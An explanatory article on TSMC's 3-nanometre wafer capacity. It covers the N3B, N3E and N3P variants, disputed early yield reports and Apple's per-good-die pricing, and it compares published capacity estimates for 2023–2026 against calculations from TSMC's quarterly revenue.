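# TSMC's 3-nanometre wafer capacity: the ramp from N3B to N3E and N3P

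## What N3 is and what a monthly wafer figure counts

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest contract chipmaker, manufacturing chips designed by companies such as Apple, Nvidia and AMD. N3 is its 3-nanometre family of manufacturing processes, in volume production since the end of 2022. Almost all of the early output went to Apple. By 2026 the designers of AI accelerators, the large processors that train and run AI models, wanted more N3 wafers than TSMC could supply, so anyone forecasting the supply of AI hardware needed to estimate how many it could process in a month. Most figures in circulation take the form "TSMC makes 150,000 3nm wafers a month", which doesn't specify which 3nm process is covered, what "makes" means, or who worked out the number.

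A wafer is a disc of silicon on which a factory, or fab, builds many copies of a chip side by side. Modern fabs use wafers 300 mm across, also called 12-inch wafers. Sawing a wafer yields the individual chips, called dies. One wafer has room for several hundred phone chips or a few dozen of the largest AI chips, so estimating the number of chips from a wafer count requires knowing the die size.

A node is a generation of manufacturing technology. Its name does not refer to any measured dimension. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead* (2023) puts the spacing between neighbouring transistor gates at 45 nanometres in the first version of N3. N3 followed N5, the 5-nanometre generation, and TSMC expresses most of N3's gains as multiples of N5.

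### N3B, N3E and N3P

Capacity figures normally cover the whole N3 family. Its versions differ in cost, yield (the share of dies that work) and the designs they support. TSMC's annual reports still use the first version's original name, N3, so "N3" there can mean either that version or the whole family. Analysts call the first version N3B.

TSMC marked the start of N3B volume production with a ceremony on 29 December 2022 at Fab 18, its complex in Tainan. The dates for N3E and N3P below come from TSMC's annual report for 2024. The layer counts are estimates from outside the company, and the density figures are TSMC's claims.

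| | N3B | N3E | N3P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume production from | End of 2022 | Fourth quarter of 2023 | Second half of 2024 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet layers | Up to 25 | Up to 19 | No figure; probably close to N3E |
| Density | 1.7 times N5 (logic) | 1.6 times N5 (logic) | 1.04 times N3E (mixed chip) |
| Can it take a design made for the version before? | – | No | Yes |

Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints the finest patterns on a chip, one layer at a time. Where the lines are too close together for a single exposure, the fab splits the pattern into two, which adds cost and time. N3B used this double patterning for some layers, and N3E dropped it. *TSMC Details 3nm Evolution* (Shilov, 2023) takes its EUV counts, 25 for N3B and 19 for N3E, from the investment bank China Renaissance and the research firm SemiAnalysis. WikiChip Fuse reached the same counts by its own reasoning. TSMC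 had disclosed that three critical layers went from double to single patterning, which WikiChip Fuse took to mean six fewer exposures, counting both the lines and the vertical connections between them. The 19 is therefore an interpretation of a vaguer statement, though a widely shared one. Shilov gives no count for N3P, but it inherits N3E's design rules, so a number near 19 is the natural guess.

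Layer counts matter for capacity because EUV machines are few and expensive, and every exposure takes machine time. Before N3 launched, SemiAnalysis, which then expected 30 to 35 exposures per wafer, estimated that ten EUV machines could handle only about 15,000 N3 wafers a month. If EUV machines are a fab's bottleneck, going from 25 exposures to 19 would let them process up to about 30% more wafers. Other equipment would probably keep the real gain below that, but an N3 fab's capacity still depends partly on which version it runs.

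James, in *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details*, notes that the simpler process's return to single patterning reduced N3's density gains. The headline multiples also overstate the gain for a whole chip in both versions, because they cover only logic circuits. The memory cells built into a chip (SRAM) are only 5% smaller in N3B than in N5, and in N3E they are no smaller. Patel and Ahmad (2022), in *TSMC’s 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?*, estimate that a typical N3E chip, half logic and the rest memory and analogue circuits, is only 1.3 times as dense as on N5. N3P prints the N3E layout about 2% smaller in each direction, which gives the density multiple of 1.04 in the table (1/0.98²).

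A chip laid out for N3B cannot be made on an N3E line without fresh design work. Reporting from TSMC's 2022 technology symposium, SemiWiki (2022) called N3E "a bit of a 'correction'", in which TSMC changed the design rules significantly to improve yield, and said that later versions would be based on N3E. N3P kept N3E's rules, so customers can reuse circuit blocks between the two. N3B is therefore a separate branch, used by few companies besides Apple. The N3E branch now also includes N3X, a high-speed version in volume production since 2025, and N3C, a cheaper version that TSMC expected to bring into volume production in 2026.

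### Capacity, starts, output and utilisation

If a fab has enough tools to process 100,000 N3 wafers a month, its installed capacity is 100,000 wafers a month. If orders fall a little short and some machines are down for repair, the fab might start only 90,000 blank wafers a month. Its wafer starts are then 90,000 a month, and its utilisation is 90%.

Each wafer then goes through roughly a thousand steps, which take four months in this invented fab. The fab's wafer output is the number of finished wafers that leave the line in a month. If the fab has been running at the same rate for a long time, output is also about 90,000, less a few wafers that break or fail. While a fab is still growing, output lags behind the number of wafers started. Suppose the fab started only 60,000 wafers in January and had worked up to 90,000 by May. In May it finishes the wafers it started in January, so its output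 is about 60,000. Reports that month could correctly give the fab's monthly figure as 100,000, 90,000 or 60,000 wafers, depending on what they count.

N3 had such a lag. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts that mass production would start in the second half of 2022 but that revenue would not come until the first quarter of 2023, because "it takes cycle time to have all those wafer out" (quoted by SemiWiki). TSMC (2024) reported that 3nm brought in 0% of its wafer revenue in 2022, the year volume production officially began, and 6% in 2023.

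The gap between capacity and output can be large even without a ramp. TSMC's *Operational Highlights* for 2023 lists company-wide capacity of 16–17 million wafers and output of 11–12 million. In 2022, both were 15–16 million. Treating the 2023 capacity figure as production would overstate output by at least a third.

Press reports on N3 seldom distinguish between capacity, output and supply. MacRumors' *TSMC on Track to Begin Volume Production of 3nm Chips in 2022* (2021) reports in a single sentence that TSMC would raise its "capacity" to 55,000 units a month in 2022 and then its "output" to 105,000 in 2023, as if both figures measured the same thing. Wccftech's *TSMC 3nm wafer supply for 175,000 monthly units remains choked* uses "wafer supply" in its headline and "monthly capacity" in its text. An older Wccftech article, *TSMC To Boost 3nm Yield & Production Next Year Claim Sources*, treats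 a future N3E "output" as growth from an initial N3E "capacity".

Confusing capacity, wafer starts and finished output matters less when a fab is nearly full. Chen and Chan report in *TSMC may soon see 3nm capacity supply fall short of demand* that industry sources put utilisation of the 3nm family above 95% in May 2024. At that level capacity and starts are nearly equal, but output still lags starts by the time it takes to finish a wafer. During a fast expansion, that lag amounts to several months of growth.

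### Who produces the estimates

TSMC publishes no monthly figure for N3 wafer capacity, starts or output. Once a year it reports the total capacity of all its fabs, which was more than 17 million 12-inch-equivalent wafers in 2025, with smaller wafers converted by area. TSMC's manufacturing page defines a "Gigafab" as a site that can process more than 100,000 wafers a month. Fab 18 is a Gigafab, but it also makes N5 wafers, so the label doesn't establish a minimum capacity for N3. In the April 2026 earnings call remarks quoted in *TSMC to Elon Musk* (Nenni, 2026), the details Wei gave about new N3 fabs were their locations and start dates.

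TSMC does not publish a count of N3 wafers, but its quarterly accounts come closest to providing one. For the last quarter of 2025, TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2026) lists shipments of 3.96 million wafers from all nodes and gives 3nm a 28% share of wafer revenue. Applying that share to shipments would give about 370,000 N3 wafers a month, which is far too high because an N3 wafer sells for much more than TSMC's average wafer. Converting the revenue share into a wafer count requires an assumption about price, which TSMC does not publish either.

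Most outside estimates first appear in Taiwanese trade and business outlets such as DigiTimes, Commercial Times, UDN and MoneyDJ, which cite unnamed people at TSMC's suppliers. A toolmaker knows how many machines it has delivered, which bears on installed capacity, and a chemicals supplier sees how much TSMC uses, which follows wafer starts. The articles usually credit only "supply chain sources", so a reader cannot tell whether a number reflects installed capacity or wafer starts.

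Brokers and research firms build their own models from equipment orders, company accounts and conversations in the industry. Brokers write for paying clients, and other people often see their numbers second-hand, in a news story or a screenshot on social media. Some consultancies also sell interviews with industry insiders. Global Semi Research (2026) based its account of N3 capacity on a single expert interview published by one such firm, Third Bridge.

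English-language sites then repeat all of this, and repetition can look like confirmation. In June 2026 TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) reported a range for monthly N3 capacity and credited the Chinese site Icsmart. Wccftech gave the same range and credited Commercial Times, so the two articles very probably go back to one estimate. Readers can also mistake a news summary for a research firm's own estimate. TrendForce is a well-known research firm, but its *TSMC’s 3nm Capacity Hits 100,000 Wafers Next Year, Driven by New Projects* (2023) summarises a MoneyDJ story and comes from a news desk that operates separately from the firm's analysts.

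### From wafers to working chips

Two standard formulas turn wafers into chips. For the number of whole dies that fit on a wafer, working or not:

gross dies per wafer ≈ πd²/4A − πd/√(2A)

Here d is the diameter of the wafer and A is the area of a die. The term πd²/4A is the area of the wafer divided by the area of a die. It overestimates the number of complete dies, because the wafer's round edge cuts off some of the rectangular dies. The term πd/√(2A) corrects for this by roughly counting the dies lost at the edge. It is the circumference of the wafer divided by the diagonal of a square die.

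On a 300 mm wafer, the formula gives 673 − 65, or about 608 dies, for a 105 mm² phone chip, and 88.4 − 23.6, or about 65 dies, for an 800 mm² AI chip. Edge losses remove about a tenth of the phone dies and more than a quarter of the AI dies. An 800 mm² die is close to the largest a fab can print in one piece, since TSMC says a single exposure covers about 830 mm². The formula ignores the saw lines between dies and the unusable outer ring of the wafer, so real counts are somewhat lower.

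The share of those dies that work is approximately:

yield ≈ exp(−A·D)

D is the defect density, the average number of chip-killing defects per square centimetre, and A is the die area in square centimetres. If defects land on the wafer randomly and independently, a die receives A·D of them on average, and the probability that it receives none is exp(−A·D).

At an illustrative defect density of 0.1 per square centimetre, the phone chip has a yield of exp(−0.105), or 90%, which leaves about 548 good dies per wafer. The AI chip has a yield of exp(−0.8), or 45%, which leaves 29. The AI chip is less than eight times as large as the phone chip, but a wafer produces only about one-nineteenth as many good dies. A "3nm yield" therefore means very little without a die size, a problem that arises with the early reports about N3B.

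TSMC does not publish D for N3, but it does offer comparisons. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's third generation 3nm node on track* (2024) reports TSMC's statement that N3E entered volume production with a defect density comparable to N5's at the same stage in 2020, and TSMC describes N3P's yield as comparable to N3E's. Anyone who wants a number for D has to assume one or calculate it from a reported yield.

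The yield formula also leaves out three things that help the manufacturer. Real defects tend to cluster on the same dies, which leaves more dies free of defects at the same average density. Designers include spare circuits, especially spare rows of memory, to replace faulty ones. And a company can switch off the broken part of a large processor and sell the rest, so an accelerator with 100 identical cores might be sold as a 90-core product. These factors matter most for big AI chips, where exp(−A·D) can be well below the share of dies that a company ends up selling. The formula also leaves out some losses, since a die without random defects can still fail because it runs too slowly or draws too much power.

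## Judging the early yield reports on N3B, and Apple's role

TSMC (2022) announced the start of 3nm volume production on 29 December 2022, describing the yields as "good" without giving a percentage. Mark Liu, then its chairman, said at the ceremony that the yield was comparable to that of 5nm, according to The Sun Daily's *TSMC starts volume production of 3NM chips* (2022). Wei again reported "good yield" on the earnings calls of April and July 2023, without a number. Every N3B yield figure in circulation therefore comes from outside the company.

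The first major products were Apple's A17 Pro, the processor of the iPhone 15 Pro, and the M3 family of Mac processors. TechInsights' *Apple APL1V02 A17 Pro Processor TSMC 3 nm FinFET Process* confirms that the A17 Pro, from a phone released on 22 September 2023, is a TSMC 3nm chip. *TSMC's 3-nm progress report* (Ahmad, 2023) cites media reports that Apple had secured all of the initial supply, while *A17 Bionic, M3 Yields At TSMC’s 3nm Process* (Sohail) gives Apple's share as 90%, citing a rumour. Neither figure comes from Apple or TSMC, but either would mean that Apple took almost all N3B output in 2023.

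In TSMC's *Q1 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023), on 20 April, Wei said that demand for N3 exceeded "our ability to supply" and was higher than TSMC had thought a year earlier, and that he expected the process to be fully utilised in 2023. Five days later, Patterson (2023) reported in EE Times, in *TSMC's 3-nm Push Faces Tool Struggles*, that analysts blamed equipment and yield problems for the shortfall. One of them, Mehdi Hosseini of Susquehanna, pointed to the cost of EUV multi-patterning. AppleInsider's *TSMC struggling with early yields of iPhone A17 and M3 Mac processors* quotes his view that 3nm would not scale until ASML, which makes the EUV machines, delivered a faster model in the second half of 2023. Wei's account and the analysts' are compatible, since a low yield raises the number of wafers needed to fill a given order of chips.

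### Where the 80% and the 55% came from

The 80% figure dates from the week of the ceremony. The Taiwanese magazine Business Next had asked analysts and industry experts for estimates, which Tom's Hardware reported in *Analysts Estimate TSMC's 3nm Yields Between 60% and 80%* (2022). The estimates ranged from 60–70% at the low end to 75–80% at the high end, with no chip or die size specified. Tom's Hardware warned that they might cover only commercial wafers or also include shuttle wafers, on which several customers test small pieces of their designs. It also mentioned a tweet by the financial analyst Dan Nystedt, who compared N3's yields with early N5 yields, which the press had put as high as 80%.

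Later articles dropped the lower estimates and the doubts. In March 2023 Ahmad wrote in the trade magazine EDN that the yield "could be as high as 80%", crediting unnamed early reports. PhoneArena's *TSMC's 3nm yield reportedly at 80%*, citing EDN Asia, restated this as a yield "in the 80% area" on Apple's chips. At eeNews Europe, Clarke's *TSMC catches Samsung, starts 3nm chip production* described the 60–80% range as "reportedly" achieved. His later article, *Samsung 3nm process yield is 'perfect'*, attributed the range to TSMC, although TSMC's announcement doesn't contain it.

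The 55% figure has a clearer origin. Brett Simpson, an analyst at Arete Research, gave it to EE Times in April 2023 for the A17 and the M3, and expected it to rise by five points or more each quarter. MacDailyNews' *TSMC struggles to fabricate enough 3nm Apple Silicon chips* (2023) reproduces the passage. Arete put the A17 at 100–110 mm², with about 620 chips per wafer, and the M3 at 135–150 mm², with about 450. Simpson introduced the 55% with "we believe", so it is an estimate rather than a leaked measurement. It also can't be exactly right for both chips, because if a 105 mm² die yields 55%, random defects alone would lower the yield of a 142 mm² die to about 44%.

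The 620 that EE Times misleadingly called a "yield" is the gross number of dies on a wafer, including defective ones. The formula for gross dies gives 620 for a die of 103 mm². If 620 were the number of working dies at a 55% yield, the wafer would have to hold more than 1,100 dies, each smaller than 60 mm².

Other estimates from 2023 mostly fall between 50% and 70%. In January, The Korea Economic Daily's *Samsung’s 3 nm chip production yield rises sharply* (2023) reported that Taiwanese media put TSMC's yield at up to 85%, while Korean industry sources said it was 50% at most. The Korean sources inferred their figure from TSMC's production and delivery schedule for Apple. Both sides had a home company to favour, since TSMC is Taiwanese and Samsung, its rival at 3nm, is Korean. In August, The Information reported that about 70% of the first 3nm chips worked, according to TechNode's *TSMC to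 eat costs of defective 3nm chips under new agreement* (2023). That is somewhat higher than the 60–65% implied by Simpson's schedule for that point. After the iPhone 15 Pro went on sale, the Korean outlet ChosunBiz still put TSMC's yield at 50–60%, according to HotHardware's *TSMC And Samsung Are Reportedly Struggling With Low 3nm Yields*.

A difference in die size could reconcile the 80% reported in December with the 55% reported in April. The passage of time can't, because yields normally rise during a ramp. At a defect density that leaves 80% of 40 mm² test dies working, about 56% of 105 mm² phone chips would work. This is only a possibility, since nobody has reported that the 80% referred to small dies, but it shows how little a yield figure establishes without a die size. For the A17 in 2023, 55–70% is the better-supported range, because the 55% was at least reported for a specific chip.

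### A 55% yield does not mean 55% good wafers

Several news sites misread Simpson's 55% figure as the share of wafers that were good. Sohail applied it to a forecast of 100,000 wafers a month and concluded that only 55,000 would be "good". PhoneArena's *Apple paying TSMC special rate for 3nm A17 Bionic, M3 production* described the rest as "frisbees or extra-large drink coasters". In July, when the figure was already three months old, TechNode drew on Sohail's article and wrote that Apple paid only for qualified wafer batches.

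Yield is the share of dies that work. At 55%, a typical wafer of A17s has about 341 working chips and 279 failures. TSMC cuts up all 100,000 wafers each month, which yields about 34 million working chips. Mistakenly counting 55,000 wafers as "good" gives the same total if every die on them works, which may be why nobody noticed the error. But if someone treats 55,000 as the wafer supply and applies the yield a second time, the total falls to only 19 million chips.

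Estimates of wafer demand depend heavily on the yield assumed. Apple would need about 290,000 wafers to get 100 million A17s at a 55% yield, and about 200,000 at 80%.

### Who paid for the bad dies

A chip designer normally buys whole wafers from TSMC and bears the cost of any dies that fail. Simpson reported that Apple would instead pay only for known good dies, those tested and found to work, for the first three or four quarters, while yields climbed to around 70%. He expected normal pricing, at $16,000–17,000 per wafer, to begin in the first half of 2024.

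At $17,000 a wafer and 620 dies, each good die costs about $50 at a 55% yield, $39 at 70% and $34 at 80%. Under a wafer contract Apple pays those amounts, so it bears the cost of low yields. Under a good-die contract the price per chip is fixed and TSMC's income per wafer varies with yield. The actual price is not public. If it were $39, the cost at a 70% yield, TSMC would collect about $13,400 for a wafer at 55%, which is $3,600 less than the wafer price, and about $19,400 at 80%, which is $2,400 more. On these numbers a return to wafer pricing at 70% would suit Apple well, because TSMC would have carried the early losses and Apple would benefit from later improvements.

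In August 2023, Ma's *How Apple Will Save Billions of Dollars on Chips for New iPhone*, in The Information, called the arrangement a "sweetheart deal". According to MacRumors' *TSMC Not Charging Apple for Defective 3nm Chips*, Apple's orders help pay for a new node's development and factories, and their volume lets TSMC learn quickly how to improve the process before it sells to others at higher prices. The claim of "billions" in savings looks high. If Apple pays $39 per good die, it saves about $11 per chip at a 55% yield, and would have to buy nearly 190 million A17s to save $2 billion. That is a lot for a chip that went into only two iPhone models in its first year. The claim would be easier to believe if the good-die price were lower.

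Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst who follows Apple's suppliers, disputed that the deal was special. In an objection that MacRumors added to its article, he said Apple always buys finished chips of agreed quality from TSMC, at a price that already covers defects. If Kuo is right, Apple pays for the failures TSMC expects, and TSMC bears only the cost of doing worse than expected. In both accounts Apple pays per working chip, but they differ on whether the price was low enough to leave TSMC with a loss on early yields, and whether Apple ever goes back to buying wafers.

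TSMC's accounts offer some indirect evidence about yield. In the *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023), chief financial officer Wendell Huang expected the N3 ramp to lower the company's gross margin by two to three percentage points in the third quarter. Shilov (2023), in *TSMC Q3 Earnings*, reports that N3 brought in 6% of revenue that quarter, about $1.03 billion. For such a small share to lower the company's margin that much, N3's own gross margin must have been some 33 to 50 points below that of everything else TSMC made. Poor yields that TSMC had to absorb would have that effect, but so would depreciation on new and partly idle equipment. Huang cited the complexity of the process and the higher average margin against which TSMC now measured it, though he also said that the yield would be better in 2024.

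The contract also affects estimates of wafer output based on revenue. At $17,000 each, $1.03 billion corresponds to about 61,000 wafers in the quarter, or 20,000 a month. If TSMC was effectively collecting $13,400 per wafer, the same revenue corresponds to 77,000 wafers, or 26,000 a month. TSMC probably finished some of those wafers before July, since Huang attributed a second-quarter rise in its inventory mainly to N3.

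### Was N3B only good enough for phone chips?

One explanation for Apple's early monopoly is that N3B's yields were tolerable for a small phone chip but far too low for a large AI chip. The yield formula from the previous section can test this. Solved for defect density, it gives D = −ln(yield)/A, where A is the chip's area, 1.05 cm² for the A17. The same density then predicts the yield of an 800 mm² chip, about 65 of which fit on a wafer.

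| Yield of the 105 mm² phone chip | Implied defects per cm² | 800 mm² chips with no defects | Defect-free 800 mm² chips per wafer | 800 mm² chips usable if 10 of 100 cores may fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.57 | 1% | fewer than 1 | 40% |
| 70% | 0.34 | 7% | 4 | 58% |
| 80% | 0.21 | 18% | 12 | 71% |

The explanation would hold if an AI chip had to be flawless. At the defect rate that gives a 55% yield on phone chips, TSMC would have to process more than one wafer for each flawless AI chip.

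AI chips can be sold with some defective cores, however. The last column assumes a hypothetical chip in which 100 identical cores fill 80% of the area and any 90 of them must work. At 0.57 defects per cm², fewer than four cores fail on an average die, so there are almost always enough spares. The other 160 mm² has no spares, so a defect there ruins the chip, and that area is free of defects on 40% of dies. The wafer then produces 26 saleable chips at a cost of about $650 each, far less than the tens of thousands of dollars that a leading accelerator sells for. The 40% is only an illustration, since real designs have more or less area without spares, but it is enough to reject the strong version of the claim, because N3B's yield made large chips expensive without ruling them out.

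AI companies had other reasons to stay away in 2023. Wei told analysts in July that TSMC could supply enough wafers for AI chips but was short of CoWoS, the packaging technology that joins a processor to its memory. A designer waiting for packaging had little to gain from a scarcer, more expensive wafer. Wei also said that AI applications were already adopting N3, but he was probably referring to design work, since Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, stayed on a 5nm-family process.

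### Most customers wait for N3E

Other companies waited largely because of price. PhoneArena's article on the 80% yield put an N3B wafer at $20,000, which is higher than Simpson's estimate for Apple, and an N5 wafer at $16,000. The article noted that AMD, Intel and Qualcomm earn their profits on the chips themselves, while Apple can recover the cost of an expensive chip through the price of a phone. N3E was expected to be cheaper and have a better yield. In 2022, TechPowerUp relayed reports that N3E's yields were much higher than N3B's. In April 2023, Wei said that N3E had passed qualification and met its yield target, and in July he described customers' designs as "starting from N3E".

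Intel was the main exception. Ahmad had listed it among the companies waiting for N3E, while Clarke expected it to join Apple as one of the first N3 customers. Intel eventually used N3B for the compute tiles, which hold the processor cores, in its Lunar Lake and Arrow Lake PC processors, launched in autumn 2024. N3B production therefore continued well after N3E had become the main version.

Apple had already begun to move away from N3B. It introduced the M4 in May 2024, only six months after the M3, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #3 nm*, and said it was built on second-generation 3nm technology, meaning N3E. The iPhone 16's processors followed in September, while the M3 family stayed on N3B.

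TSMC has continued to describe N3E and N3P yields only by comparison with earlier processes. Liu likened N3B's yield to 5nm's in 2022, yet TSMC also presents better yield as one of N3E's advantages over N3B. These comparisons are too loose to give a defect density for N3E or N3P. The 0.57 derived from Simpson's estimate can't be used for them either, because it describes N3B in its first months of production. An AI chip made on N3P in 2026 uses a simpler process that has had several more years of refinement.

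## Estimating N3 capacity from 2023 to the end of 2026

Published estimates suggest that TSMC's N3 capacity was about 100,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 120,000 to 130,000 a year later. They suggest it would reach about 180,000 by the end of 2026. TSMC has confirmed none of these numbers. Several other estimates conflict with them, partly because news sites have dropped dates or mixed up capacity and wafer starts.

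### 2023 to 2025

The earliest forecasts were about a year too early. In 2021 MacRumors relayed a forecast of 105,000 wafers a month for 2023, and in 2023 Sohail's article on Apple's yields used 100,000. But N3's revenue in the third quarter of 2023 corresponds to only 20,000 to 26,000 wafers a month. The MoneyDJ story that TrendForce summarised in 2023 forecast 100,000 for 2024, which proved accurate. Sohail's *TSMC’s 3nm Process Has Entered ‘Golden Period Of Mass Production’* relays a Commercial Times report from late 2025 that production was 100,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024.

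According to the same article, production had reached 100,000 to 110,000 wafers a month by late 2025 and could reach 160,000 by the end of that year. The 160,000 was most likely a target for 2026, because reaching it in 2025 would have required TSMC to add at least 50,000 wafers a month in a matter of weeks. Global Semi Research says one phase, or building stage, of a TSMC fab typically produces 25,000 wafers a month and takes about a year to reach full production. TechNode's *NVIDIA CEO visits Taiwan to secure additional AI chip orders* (2025) describes what looks like the same expansion, from 100,000 to 160,000 wafers at Fab 18B in Tainan, with more than 35,000 of the extra wafers for Nvidia, but gives no completion date.

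Two later reports give different figures for the end of 2025. TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Capacity May Hit 180K Wafers by 2026* (2026) cites the Taiwanese newspaper Economic Daily News for a monthly output of 120,000 to 130,000 wafers. The industry expert behind Global Semi Research's account put capacity above 150,000, which may be a nominal figure. Fab 18B has eight phases, and the last two were still ramping up in January 2026. At 25,000 wafers each, the other six come to 150,000. If the expert counted this way, both reports could be right, because output lags behind capacity during an expansion.

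### The 2026 estimates

Early forecasts for the end of 2026 were too low. Economic Daily News reported in April that supply-chain expectations for year-end had risen from 150,000 wafers a month to 180,000. In August the newspaper's sources, quoted in TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026), said that starts had risen to nearly 150,000 a month in the first half of the year and could reach 180,000 early in the fourth quarter. By this account, TSMC reached the original year-end figure about six months early.

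The broker Wedbush gave the same two numbers, according to a Commercial Times story summarised in TrendForce's *TSMC’s 3nm Reportedly to Overtake 5nm as Top Revenue Node in 2H26* (2026). The figures and dates match those in Economic Daily News so closely that Wedbush's estimate may not be independent. *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대* (정, 2026), published on the Korean site iNews24 on 14 September, gives another version. It cites United Daily News, which belongs to the same group as Economic Daily News, for 180,000 at the end of 2026 and 210,000 by mid-2027. This version at least has a plausible origin, since TSMC had reportedly just shared its 2027 expansion plans with suppliers.

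TechNode reported a higher range for the second quarter of 2026, 160,000 to 175,000, but that range was for capacity, while the 150,000 refers to wafer starts over the half-year. If capacity climbed steadily from 125,000 at the start of January to 170,000 at the end of June, and TSMC used all of it, starts would average about 148,000. Idle tools are a less likely explanation for the gap, because Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that N3 was still in short supply late in the third quarter.

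Global Semi Research has the highest forecast for the end of 2026, at 180,000 to 200,000, or possibly 220,000 if TSMC finishes converting part of Fab 15B in Taichung in time. It counts that conversion twice, once in the 220,000 and again in the growth from 200,000 to 250,000 that it expects in 2027. Reaching even 200,000 would require all eight phases of Fab 18B to run at nominal capacity. The 180,000 figure has better support, though most of it comes from a single newspaper group.

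| Period | Wafers a month | Date of estimate | Origin | Forecast or report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 105,000 | 2021 | Relayed by MacRumors | Forecast |
| End of 2023 | 100,000 | 2023 | Relayed by Sohail | Forecast |
| 2024 | 100,000 | 2023 | MoneyDJ, via TrendForce | Forecast |
| End of 2024 | 100,000 | Late 2025 | Commercial Times, via Sohail | Report |
| End of 2025 (probably meant 2026) | 160,000 | Late 2025 | Commercial Times, via Sohail | Forecast |
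| End of 2025 | Over 150,000 | January 2026 | Third Bridge's expert, via Global Semi Research | Report |
| End of 2025 | 120,000–130,000 | April 2026 | Economic Daily News, via TrendForce | Report |
| First half of 2026 | Nearly 150,000 starts | August 2026 | Economic Daily News, via TrendForce | Report |
| First half of 2026 | 150,000 starts | September 2026 | Wedbush, via TrendForce | Report |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 160,000–175,000 | June 2026 | Icsmart, via TechNode | Report |
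| Early fourth quarter of 2026 | 180,000 starts | August 2026 | Economic Daily News, via TrendForce | Forecast |
| Early fourth quarter of 2026 | 180,000 starts | September 2026 | Wedbush, via TrendForce | Forecast |
| End of 2026 | 180,000–200,000, possibly 220,000 | January 2026 | Third Bridge's expert, via Global Semi Research | Forecast |
| End of 2026 | 180,000 (previously 150,000) | April 2026 | Economic Daily News, via TrendForce | Forecast |
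| End of 2026 | 180,000 | September 2026 | United Daily News, via 정 | Forecast |
| Mid-2027 | 210,000 | September 2026 | United Daily News, via 정 | Forecast |

The forecasts of N3 capacity for 2023 proved too high after N3B's difficult start. The original forecast for 2026 was too low, and TSMC's past practice helps explain why. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), on 16 April, Wei said that "historically, we do not add additional capacity to a node" that has reached its target. Anyone who had modelled N3 on earlier nodes would therefore have expected its capacity to level off. Wei then announced that TSMC would add N3 capacity because of demand from AI.

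### Checking an estimate against TSMC's accounts

TSMC's quarterly accounts allow a check that doesn't depend on supply-chain sources:

monthly N3 wafers ≈ total revenue × wafers' share of revenue × N3's share of wafer revenue ÷ 3 ÷ price per wafer

For the second quarter of 2026, TSMC (2026) reported revenue of $40.2 billion and an N3 share of 30%. The other two inputs are estimates. Besides wafers, TSMC earns money from packaging, testing and making photomasks, the stencils that carry a chip's pattern. Advanced packaging alone was approaching 10% of revenue in October 2025, according to Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*. Allowing for testing and masks as well, wafers probably bring in 85–90% of revenue.

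The price is much less certain. The published prices for N3 wafers date from 2023, when Simpson gave $16,000–17,000 for Apple and PhoneArena gave $20,000. In June 2026 TechNode reported that TSMC was planning "another" increase of up to 15% for the second half of the year, which implies prices had already gone up at least once. Adding 15% to $20,000 gives $23,000, but both figures may be too low for 2026.

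If wafers made up 85% of TSMC's revenue in the second quarter, they brought in $34.2 billion across all nodes. N3's 30% share of that is $10.25 billion, or $3.42 billion a month, equivalent to 171,000 wafers a month at $20,000 each. If wafers made up 90% of revenue, the estimate rises to 181,000. A price of $23,000 lowers the range to 149,000–157,000. A $3,000 change in price thus moves the estimate by more than 20,000 wafers a month, about as much as the published estimates for that period differ, so this method is too imprecise to determine which of them is right. TSMC also rounds N3's share to a whole percentage point, which adds an uncertainty of about ±3,000 wafers a month.

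The next table repeats the calculation for five quarters. The 2025 figures come from TSMC's results published in October (TSMC, 2025) and January (TSMC, 2026), and the figures for the first quarter of 2026 come from TSMC (2026). *台积电法说会* (张) provides a Chinese transcript of TSMC's October earnings call for the third quarter.

| Quarter | Revenue | N3's share of wafer revenue | Monthly wafers at $20,000 | Monthly wafers at $23,000 |
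|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | $33.1 billion | 23% | 108,000–114,000 | 94,000–99,000 |
| Fourth, 2025 | $33.7 billion | 28% | 134,000–142,000 | 116,000–123,000 |
| First, 2026 | $35.9 billion | 25% | 127,000–135,000 | 111,000–117,000 |
| Second, 2026 | $40.2 billion | 30% | 171,000–181,000 | 149,000–157,000 |
| Third, 2026 | $46.7 billion | 33% | 218,000–231,000 | 190,000–201,000 |

Fourth-quarter sales are evidence in the dispute about capacity at the end of 2025. If TSMC was selling 150,000 N3 wafers a month that quarter, it was getting only $17,800–18,900 for each, less than the $20,000 reported in 2023. At 125,000 a month, it was getting $21,400–22,700, which is more plausible. This supports an estimate of 120,000–130,000 wafers a month for output, but it is little evidence of how much capacity TSMC had in tools it had only just installed.

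For the third quarter of 2026, even the $23,000 price implies more wafers than any published capacity estimate for that quarter. The most likely explanation is that this price is too low. Sales of 150,000 to 175,000 wafers a month would imply $25,000–31,000 per wafer. Huang's forecast that N3's gross margin would pass the company average in the second half of 2026 fits with rising prices, although the use of older, largely depreciated equipment would also raise the margin. Any contracts that price good dies instead of wafers, as Apple's did in 2023, add to the uncertainty.

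Comparing two quarters avoids the need to know the price level. If wafers' share of total revenue stayed the same, N3 revenue grew by 28% from the second quarter to the third. If the full 15% price increase applied from July, the number of wafers grew by only 11%, from 150,000 a month in the second quarter to 167,000 in the third. Without any price increase, the third-quarter figure would be 192,000. The lower figure falls between the 150,000 reported for the first half of the year and the 180,000 forecast for early in the fourth quarter. This is only mild support, because the calculation assumes the 150,000 is correct.

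### The lag between starts and revenue

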